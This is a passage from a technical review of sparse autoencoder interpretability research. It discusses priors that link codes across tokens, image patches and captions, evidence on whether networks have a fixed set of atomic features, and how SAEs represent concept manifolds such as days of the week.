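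The evidence for cleaner features is mixed. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that, on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts, matching pursuit recovered the relations between and within levels, as long as concepts at the same level didn't overlap too much. Matryoshka kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. On CLIP, which represents both images and captions, ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents for one or the other, while matching pursuit learned many that responded to both. However, the score used in this test doesn't distinguish latents that represent a concept shared by images and text from latents that respond to unrelated things in each.

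The tree of 20 concepts is also a fairly easy test, because it has far fewer chance overlaps between directions than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data. On that data, matching pursuit reconstructed best but recovered the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that it also scores poorly on *SAEBench* for language models. Matching pursuit changes the features an SAE learns, but the existing evidence suggests that, at the scale of a language model, this helps reconstruction more than interpretability.

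## Priors that link the codes of related inputs

The code priors in the previous section all apply to one activation at a time. But neighboring tokens usually share a topic, and adjacent patches of a photograph often show the same object. In several recent SAEs, the training loss for one code therefore depends on the codes of related inputs.

### What adding up the penalty assumes

For a text of T tokens, an ordinary SAE's loss contains the sum λR(z₁) + … + λR(z_T), where zₜ now means the whole code of token t and R is the sparsity penalty. In the Bayesian interpretation, this sum is the negative logarithm of the prior, apart from scale and a constant. The prior is therefore

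p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)).

A distribution that splits into one factor per token, all of the same form, assumes that tokens are independent and that expected sparsity is the same at every position. Lubana and colleagues argue that the common kinds of SAE make both assumptions. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents in a batch rather than the number for each token, but it doesn't take into account which tokens are neighbors.

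Real activations are far from independent. Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the space spanned by the activations of earlier tokens, and 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of this would happen by chance, since 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly, and possibly more if a few directions dominated. Lubana and colleagues also found that activations vary along more dimensions later in a text, which conflicts with the assumption of constant sparsity.

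Even under an independence prior, similar neighboring activations will often have similar codes, because the codes have to reconstruct nearly the same thing. The prior matters when several codes fit equally well. In the earlier worked example, the codes (3, 5, 0) and (0, 1, 5) both reconstructed the activation (3, 5) exactly. Suppose two neighboring tokens both have activations very close to (3, 5). A TopK SAE with K = 2 could use the first code for one token and the second for the other without increasing its loss. A penalty on the squared difference between neighboring codes would add about 3² + 4² + 5² = 50 to the loss for this switch, and almost nothing if both tokens kept the same code.

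### Separating what the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable code as a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse encoder represents the remainder, which is the novel part. If the activation is (3, 5) and its predictable part is (3, 4), the novel part is (0, 1), which a single latent can represent. The loss is the squared error of the combined reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty on the novel code. The prior still assumes independence, but only for the novel codes.

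The "predictable" part is the part of the activation that the method can build from the context. It is not a forecast made without seeing the current token, because that token helps determine how much weight each earlier token gets.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as BatchTopK, with an NMSE of 0.139 against BatchTopK's 0.152 on stories, 0.139 for both on web text, and 0.152 against 0.149 on code. However, the predictable code has no sparsity limit, so the two weren't compared at equal L0.

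The predictable code captured slow changes in the text much better than ordinary SAEs did. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing and a quickly changing half and used CKA to compare each half with the codes. For the slow half, the predictable code scored 0.75 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. For the fast half, the predictable code scored 0.18 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.54. In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when both tokens came from the same event. Ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity even within an event. In chat transcripts, the predictable codes also separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

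These results are partly built in, because adjacent tokens have almost the same context and codes that average over the context will usually change slowly. The same problem affects a test on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues expected the subject and verb to be about as similar as in the unambiguous "The sailors man the boat". The predictable code met this expectation and ordinary SAEs didn't, but a code that depends only weakly on the current word could also meet it.

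Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma a random walk over a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, and it learned from the context which words could follow each other. They then replaced the final token's representation with that of another node. The model's next-word predictions changed to match the new node's neighbors for four of the nine nodes when they used the predictable codes, and for none when they used the other codes. The predictable codes therefore contain information that the model uses, at least in some cases.

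These results don't show that the predictable code's individual latents can be named, since many can be active at once and most of the tests compare whole codes. Lubana and colleagues demonstrate automated descriptions on the novel code instead, whose latents looked much like those of an ordinary SAE. Training can also fail when the novel part takes over the reconstruction. This happened often with Llama models until the researchers switched the novel encoder from TopK to BatchTopK.

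### Rewarding similar codes on adjacent tokens

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole code sparse and links tokens through the loss. The first 20% of the latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE. A contrastive term encourages these high-level latents to have similar values on adjacent tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. The remaining latents don't have this constraint, so they can represent individual words and grammar.

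The comparison with other texts prevents the trivial solution of using the same code everywhere. Suppose the batch contains only one other text. If a token's high-level code has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the previous token's code and 0.1 with the code from the other text, the term for that token is ln(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.37. If all the codes were the same, the term would rise to ln 2, or about 0.69.

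Bhalla and colleagues tested the codes with k-latent probes for three kinds of label on exam questions. The labels were the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the first two and about as well on the third. The cost in reconstruction was small:

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Change between tokens, high-level latents | Change between tokens, all latents | Description score |
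|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | – | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | – | 0.13 | 0.83 |

The high-level latents became smoother, but the code as a whole barely did, because the remaining latents changed more from token to token than in a Matryoshka SAE. The prior therefore mainly separated slowly and quickly changing information into different latents. It did not improve the automated description scores.

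The probe that predicts which question a token came from is weak evidence for better features, because the contrastive term already trains the code to distinguish texts. The probe that predicts the question's subject is more informative. The subject also stays constant throughout a question, which favors smooth latents, but the loss never trains the codes of two different genetics questions to be similar. If anything, it pushes them apart when both questions are in the same batch.

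The contrast with other texts also seems to matter more than simple smoothing. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive term on Pythia-160M with a squared penalty on differences between adjacent codes, five-latent probes lost 7 points of accuracy on subjects and 10 on questions. In another variation, they compared each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens back, instead of the one just before it. Accuracy rose by 11 points on questions, fell by 10 on parts of speech and barely changed on subjects. The high-level latents were equally smooth in both versions, so the choice of tokens to link affects what the latents represent in ways that smoothness doesn't measure.

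When used for steering on 30 concepts, the high-level latents of Temporal SAEs also gave a better tradeoff between expressing the concept and keeping the text coherent. Steering usually adds the same atom at every token, which suits latents that stay active throughout a passage. Smoothness is therefore useful for steering whether or not it makes the latents easier to name.

### Encoding longer passages

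A concept can matter throughout a passage without being active on adjacent tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, point out that conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions. They average the activations over a whole turn in a conversation and train an SAE on the average. If a latent has a value of 10 on three of a turn's 30 tokens, its average is 1, whether or not the three tokens are adjacent. Latents for particular words tend to have small averages, so they are less likely to appear in the sparse code.

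On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an SAE trained this way had an NMSE of 0.097 on turn averages, compared with 0.355 for an SAE trained on tokens. On individual tokens, the first SAE's NMSE was 1.80, worse than always outputting zero, while the token SAE's was 0.162. A combined version, which had to reconstruct both and used half its latents for the averages, had an NMSE of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, so one dictionary can reconstruct both fairly well.

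Der and colleagues describe a chatbot wrongly answering that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The token SAE's most active latents covered digits and arithmetic but not the error. Der and colleagues chose such examples by hand, but a language model also judged that turn-averaged latents described turns more completely.

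In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of averaging from the effect of linking passages. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The Cross-Chunk SAE uses one passage to predict the average activation of the next. The language model processes the two passages separately, so the Cross-Chunk SAE can't use traces of the second passage in the first to make its prediction.

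They trained both on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and compared them with BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs that had the same number of latents. They drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE and counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that a simple rule about wording or punctuation couldn't explain. By this test, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK. After Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the places where a model reconsidered its reasoning, while both token SAEs detected under 5%.

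Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. This task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training objective, so its lead is unsurprising. Mean-Chunk's results are more informative because its training never links two passages, yet it did better than both token SAEs at retrieval.

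Averaging helps partly because it discards information that a researcher may not want, but it also discards where in the passage a concept appears. An ordinary SAE's narrower latents may be more useful to someone who wants to know which word triggered a latent.

### Smooth and local codes for images

An ordinary SAE makes the same independence assumption about the patches of an image. Shuffling the patches and their codes together doesn't change its loss, so the loss doesn't distinguish a grass latent that is active across a lawn from one that is active on the same number of scattered patches.

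*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) found that in the image model DINOv2, a patch's neighbors explain more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. The paper's Spatial-SAE gives each patch a code z = s + r. The smooth code s represents content that continues across neighboring patches, such as a lawn, and the local code r represents content that doesn't, such as an edge or a small object.

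The loss contains squared error, separate L1 penalties on s and r, and a graph penalty of

(μ/2) × [Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²].

The sums with wᵢⱼ run over pairs of neighboring patches, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of their link. The first term penalizes smooth codes that differ between neighbors. The last term rewards local codes for differing, which on its own would let the loss fall without limit. The middle term prevents this by penalizing large local codes. Its coefficient κ comes from the graph and is the smallest value that guarantees a nonnegative local penalty.

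For three patches in a row with links of strength 1, κ is 3. The table gives the penalty on a single latent, before multiplying by μ/2:

| Latent's values on the three patches | Penalty if the latent is smooth | Penalty if it is local |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 36 |
| 2, 0, 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 8 | 4 |

The penalty is zero for a smooth latent that covers all three patches and 8 if there is a gap in the middle. An isolated activation has a lower penalty as a local latent than as a smooth one. The penalty therefore favors representing large regions with the smooth code and isolated details with the local code.

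Spatial-SAE gives each of the two codes its own part of the dictionary. An attention layer computes a patch's smooth code from the neighboring patches, not the patch itself, and a second encoder computes the local code from what the smooth code fails to reconstruct. Spatial-SAE thus changes the encoder as well as the loss, and the smooth code would be fairly smooth even without the penalty.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic images with known concepts, some spread over regions and others confined to small spots. They compared Spatial-SAEs with ordinary SAEs in 300 matched runs for each of four sparsity rules. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better:

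| Measure | JumpReLU | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Atoms match true directions (MCC) | 98.7% | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Concept detection (F1) | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Less polysemantic | 96.0% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% |

With TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU, the concepts became cleaner and reconstruction got worse, as the rate-distortion-polysemanticity theory predicts. But with JumpReLU, reconstruction improved in every run, and concept recovery improved in nearly all of them. Cleaner features and better reconstruction are therefore compatible in at least some trained SAEs.

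One possible explanation is that the ordinary JumpReLU SAE was far from its best, which left room to improve both. Another is that Spatial-SAE's encoder can use neighboring patches to choose a code, which an ordinary encoder can't do. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right. The win rates also don't show how large the improvements were.

The synthetic data did not come directly from the prior, but they had the same division into smooth and local concepts, so this was a favorable test. Mencattini and colleagues also checked whether the two-part encoder alone was responsible by comparing the same SAE with and without the graph penalty. Adding the penalty raised F1 throughout the sweep, by up to 6.9 points when they tuned μ well.

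They then trained SAEs on DINOv2 activations for photographs with labelled regions. For each class of object or surface, they found the best single latent and divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe. With TopK, Spatial-SAE raised this normalized F1 from 57.5 to 65.4. It also raised region coherence, which compares the similarity of codes within a labelled region with the similarity across its boundary at the same distance, from 15.5 to 25.9. In blind ratings by a language model, Spatial-SAE's latents scored higher for clean maps and for consistent meaning with all four sparsity rules. Such automated ratings are only moderately reliable, and these came from a single training seed.

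Spatial-SAE reconstructed these photographs less accurately than the ordinary SAE, mainly in fine detail. The ordinary SAE's explained variance was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts mostly lie in the slow patterns, and the labelled regions support this. But a researcher interested in textures, boundaries or small objects might want the detail that Spatial-SAE loses.

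### Linking images and captions

A prior can also link inputs of different kinds. Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and their captions in one shared space, so an SAE can use the same dictionary for both. Ideally, one latent for "elephant" would be active for both a photograph of an elephant and the word. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that most latents respond only to images or only to text, although pairs of image and text latents often respond to related content.

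Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, propose the Iso-Energy assumption, which says that a latent for a shared concept should have the same average squared value on images and on text. To encourage this, they train matching-pursuit SAEs with a small reward for cosine similarity between the code of an image and the code of its caption. The reward encourages more than the assumption requires, because a latent can have equal averages on images and text without being active on both an image and its caption.

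They report that the reward changes the dictionary "without harming reconstruction". Reconstruction was in fact slightly worse for five of the six models they tested:

| Model | Variance explained, ordinary SAE | Variance explained, with reward | Shared-latent ratio, ordinary SAE | Shared-latent ratio, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.859 | 0.837 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| CLIP-L | 0.793 | 0.787 | 1.57 | 4.09 |
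| OpenCLIP | 0.754 | 0.742 | 4.07 | 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.755 | 0.747 | 8.74 | 16.58 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 | 0.784 | 1.37 | 2.18 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

The losses are small partly because Dhimoïla and colleagues set the strength of the reward to the largest value that kept explained variance within 0.05 of the ordinary SAE's. The result shows that a noticeably different dictionary can reconstruct almost as well, but it doesn't show that the prior has no downside.

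The shared-latent ratio measures how much of the match between images and captions comes from latents that respond to both, relative to latents that respond to only one. The reward raises this ratio almost by design, so a better test is to remove the single-input latents and see whether captions still retrieve the right images. On CLIP, removing them reduced retrieval by 0.125 with the reward and by 0.224 without it, so the reward had moved some useful information into the shared latents.

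Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question whether images and text share directions at all in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings, then found the best latent in each SAE for each of 65 labelled object categories. The average cosine distance between the two latents' atoms was 0.511, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. Atoms from two SAEs trained on the same kind of input were closer together, so differences between training runs don't fully explain the gap.

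If a concept's image and text directions differ, an SAE with one latent for both can't reconstruct both exactly. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.5. The best shared atom lies halfway between them and misses a quarter of the concept's squared length in each. Two separate atoms miss nothing, so squared error alone favors separate image and text latents. Lee and colleagues prove that, in this one-concept case, a strong enough reward for matching codes makes the SAE switch to the shared atom.

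Dhimoïla and colleagues' own synthetic tests are consistent with this. The reward raised the accuracy of matching learned latents to true ones from 0.29 to 0.52 when shared concepts had identical directions in both kinds of input, but had no effect when the directions differed. If Lee and colleagues' measurements are right, CLIP is closer to the second case.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CLIP, the reward did not help retrieval. Codes from a shared SAE ranked the right caption first for 6.1% of images without the reward and 4.7% with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Training separate SAEs and then pairing latents that were active on matching images and captions raised the figure to 16.0%, with slightly lower reconstruction error. However, these were TopK SAEs, so the reward might work better with the matching-pursuit encoder that Dhimoïla and colleagues designed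 it for.

### Better features or smoother codes

Most priors in this section make codes more alike across tokens, patches or kinds of input, and many of the tests reward that similarity. Suppose an object covers ten patches and a latent is active on six of them and nowhere else. Its precision is 1, its recall 0.6 and its F1 0.75. Blurring the latent's map so that it covers all ten patches and two others raises F1 to 0.91, even though the atom and the concept it represents haven't changed. Spatial-SAE's gain in normalized F1 on photographs could come partly from filling gaps in this way, and the region coherence metric is even closer to what its penalty encourages.

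A direct control would be to smooth an ordinary SAE's codes after training and score them again. If they scored as well as the codes from Spatial-SAE or the Temporal SAE, the prior would have improved the codes without improving the dictionary's directions. Smoothed codes would still be useful for locating an object or following a topic.

The best evidence for better directions is Spatial-SAE's MCC on synthetic data, because MCC depends only on the atoms. It improved in at least 85% of runs with every sparsity rule. No equivalent score exists for DINOv2 or a language model. Mean-Chunk also detects reconsidered reasoning when there are no cue words, which is hard to attribute to smoothness alone. This shows that a latent responds to the right passages, but not that its atom is correct.

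In one study of video, smoothness and interpretability did not go together. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the contrastive term from Temporal SAEs to consecutive frames. The average correlation between one frame and the next was 0.435 in DINOv2's activations but only 0.277 in the latents of an ordinary TopK SAE, so some concepts switched on and off while the scene barely changed. With a strong contrastive term and Matryoshka groups, the correlation rose to 0.462, so the latents were steadier than the activations they described.

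The latents did not become more monosemantic. Dokme and Vishwanath scored each latent by how similar its most strongly activating clips were. With DINOv2 as the similarity measure, the ordinary SAE scored 0.365 and the contrastive version with Matryoshka groups scored 0.326. With CLIP, they scored 0.681 and 0.670. The steadier codes of the best contrastive versions did improve action recognition by 3.9 points over the raw activations.

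## Whether a network has one set of features to recover

A prior can be right or wrong about a real network only if the network, like synthetic data, has a definite set of features to find. Some researchers think that it does and that each feature is a direction. Others think that many concepts are curves or surfaces, which no single direction can represent. A third group thinks that the network's own neurons are the right units, in which case part of the network already has a dictionary.

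### A fixed list of directions

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* starts from the linear representation hypothesis, with at most K features active at once, and adds two assumptions. The directions must be distinct enough for the activation to determine each feature's strength, and every combination of K features must occur, with strengths that vary freely. The decomposition is then unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary with suitably distinct directions can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active entries, and one that is smaller by even a single entry needs at least 2K active entries for some inputs. The paper calls the features in this decomposition atomic. (An atomic feature belongs to the network, while an atom is still a direction in an SAE's dictionary.)

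This result doesn't contradict the four-token example, in which a combined atom made the code sparser, because that example doesn't meet the assumption about strengths. Both concepts in that example always had strength 1, so the atom v₁ + v₂ could replace them. If their strengths varied freely, the network would produce activations such as v₁ + 3v₂, which the combined atom can't reconstruct alone. Concepts linked by definition, such as "short" and "starts with S", break the assumption about combinations.

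Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the network has features, and the paper's recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that depends on how exact the recovery must be. Larger SAEs should therefore recover more features, starting with the most common. The reason is that when the features left out are rare, an SAE gains little by distorting the atoms of common features to cover them. In the earlier example with three concepts and two atoms, the concept left out was as common as the other two, and the best dictionary did mix concepts.

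The theorem assumes that the SAE uses the right number of active latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. Its guarantee is also weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. With C = 1, the guarantee then covers about √m features, or 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. SAEs in the paper's simulations recovered a much larger fraction, so the theorem predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

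### Three predictions

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, and that SAEs trained on different texts will share latents for features that are common in both. According to a version of the theorem for hierarchies, a large enough SAE will have latents for both a general concept and its special cases, even if medium-sized SAEs lose the general one.

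The paper tests these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. The TopK SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and two latents counted as a match if their atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. Comparing activation patterns instead of atoms gave 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the Nemotron model. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

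SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Some of the collections overlapped or were random samples of the same data, so the lower end of the range is more informative.

The paper tested the prediction about hierarchies on labelled data for letter prefixes, cities and biological species. At every level of the hierarchies, one of the two largest SAEs had the best average detection. The table shows how the latent for words starting with "a" changed across the Gemini SAEs. Each entry under a prefix is the share of inputs with that prefix on which the latent was active.

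| Latents in SAE | Active per text (K) | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The medium-sized SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", whose atoms also contained part of the general "a" direction. In the largest SAE, the general latent covered the whole family again. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest one, so tight sparsity was probably the main cause. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that setting L0 too low mixes concepts.

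These results support the theory, but persistence alone doesn't show that a complete list of features exists. SAEs of every size would tend to learn a latent for any common and distinctive kind of text, whether or not the rest of the network's content divides up as neatly. The paper also suggests that different models might share the same atomic features. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 11,000 latents, or 8%, matched at an activation correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 matched at 0.5. The theory's predictions still need testing on the residual stream, the running total that a language model's layers read from and add to, where researchers often train SAEs.

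### Latents that change with size and seed

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. In an SAE for GPT-2 small with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 latents, and adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information altogether. The recovery principle predicts this too, so it doesn't count against atomic features.

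Their other test is a stronger challenge to the idea that a network has one set of features. They trained a second SAE on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents, and it rebuilt each atom from an average of about four more basic directions. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with "E". Given only descriptions of the components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. Leask and colleagues attribute such combined latents to sparsity.

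The atomic theory can explain this result too. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, but their L0 rose only from 35 to 44. In the tests of the atomic theory, K rose from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. When an SAE has many spare latents but can activate only a few at once, training strongly favors latents that represent combinations. Repeating the decomposition on SAEs with a higher L0 would show whether the combinations go away. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. And a network could treat Einstein as a single unit even if his direction is similar to those of other scientists.

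Changing only the random seed can also change the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared only if its encoder directions and its atoms both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Even after nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others, and some of these had good automated descriptions, so a single SAE can miss concepts that another run would have found.

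Of their other findings, one supports the atomic theory and one counts against it. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, which makes sense if SAEs recover the true features only when their error is close to the minimum. But allowing more active latents reduced the overlap, which should have increased if seeds disagreed mainly because sparsity was too tight.

The differences between seeds look less stark in a larger study. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%. Many latents appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between. Removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents mostly responded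 to rare details such as word fragments, capitalization and punctuation.

| Study | Activations | Latents | What changed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Text embeddings | 4,096 | SAE size | 69–73% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Text embeddings | 16,384 | Training text | 26–59% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Seed | 42% |
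| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Seed | about 75% |

These numbers mostly don't conflict, because they come from different models, SAE sizes and comparisons. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter test, which required the encoder directions to match. All the studies found some latents that recur and others that don't. They differ on whether the latents that don't recur reflect a failure to find a fixed list of features or are a sign that no such list exists.

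The cosine threshold of 0.7 makes this harder to settle. An atom that mixes two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. An atom that mixes three perpendicular features equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as new, although it lies entirely within the space those three features span. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in real SAEs, where the unstable atoms differed between seeds but together covered much the same part of activation space each time.

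If features are atomic, a good SAE objective is close to the standard one, which minimizes squared error. The SAE would need many latents, the right number of them active, and enough training to bring the error close to its minimum. Matryoshka groups and other priors about hierarchy would mainly help SAEs that are too small or too sparse. A task prior would probably change which features an SAE recovers first, since errors on a rare but important feature would be weighted more heavily.

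The best evidence against atomic features would be that the number of latents shared across independent seeds stopped growing as SAEs got larger, provided the SAEs had equally low error and a suitable L0. A fall in the percentage of shared latents isn't enough, because their number can still rise. If the percentage fell from 42% of 32,768 latents to 30% of 131,072, the number shared would rise from about 13,800 to 39,300.

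### Concepts that form curves

Under the atomic theory, a feature is the same feature at any strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. The results are good evidence that the effect of steering isn't always proportional to its strength, but weaker evidence about how ordinary activations decompose into features.

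Concepts with several related values, such as days, years, colors and temperatures, pose another challenge. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* models an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces. A direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight line. The paper doesn't claim that real networks fit this model exactly, and it calls the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope.

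The days of the week show why an SAE might hide such a curve. Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. An SAE could use four atoms, pointing right, up, left and down, and combine them to reach any point on the circle. Or it could learn one atom for each day.

| Day | Position | Code with four atoms | Code with seven atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | right 1 | Monday 1 |
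| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | right 0.62, up 0.78 | Tuesday 1 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | left 0.22, up 0.97 | Wednesday 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every day exactly. The one with four atoms uses about 1.9 active latents on average, and the one with seven uses only one, so an ordinary sparsity penalty favors seven atoms if the dictionary has room for them. Each of the seven latents is also easy to name. But nothing in the code shows that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, or that the days form a circle.

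In the paper's terms, an SAE captures a manifold when it uses one small, fixed group of latents for the whole manifold, and tiles it when it uses different latents for different parts. Tiling can be shattering, where the latents divide the manifold into nearly separate pieces, or dilution, where many overlapping latents are active at once and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. As K increased, TopK SAEs trained on synthetic manifolds went from shattering to capture to dilution, with the best capture at about K = 4.

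On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper tested L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 64 to 256 active latents. None represented the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as more latents contributed, even when they far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. Among the latents that responded to years, some tracked the final digit and were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Looking at one of these latents alone would show only a small part of how the network represents dates.

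There is also evidence that Llama uses these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

Manifolds could explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, because an SAE can tile the same curve in many equally good ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents cover a reproducible region, which supports this. But many of their unstable latents responded to word fragments and punctuation, which aren't obviously points on a curve, so manifolds probably aren't the whole explanation.

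Supporters of atomic features can reply that a ring in a plot is compatible with both views. If each day has its own perpendicular direction, but a text about one day also weakly activates the features for the days before and after it, the seven days' average activations will form a ring when projected onto their two main dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* shows that correlated activations can produce manifolds in this way, and that small groups of latents trace out the manifolds for dates and colors.

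If manifolds are the real units, a good objective would reward an SAE for using few manifolds instead of few latents. One way is to divide the latents into groups and penalize the length of each group's code. In the example, Tuesday's code in the four-atom dictionary has a length of √(0.62² + 0.78²) = 1, as does the code for every other day. The penalty is then the same as for seven separate atoms, so the smaller dictionary is no longer at a disadvantage. Without such an objective, researchers have to group latents after training. The paper does this by looking for latents that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This method recovered known manifolds for temperature and color, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their atoms did not work well.

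Temperature would be a better test case than days of the week because it has no natural divisions. If SAEs trained from different seeds always divided it at the same points, that would be evidence for atomic features over a continuous manifold. It would also be evidence for atomic features if moving activations between those points did not change the model's output gradually. If the divisions moved from seed to seed while the overall curve stayed the same, the manifold view would be much more plausible.

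### The network's own neurons

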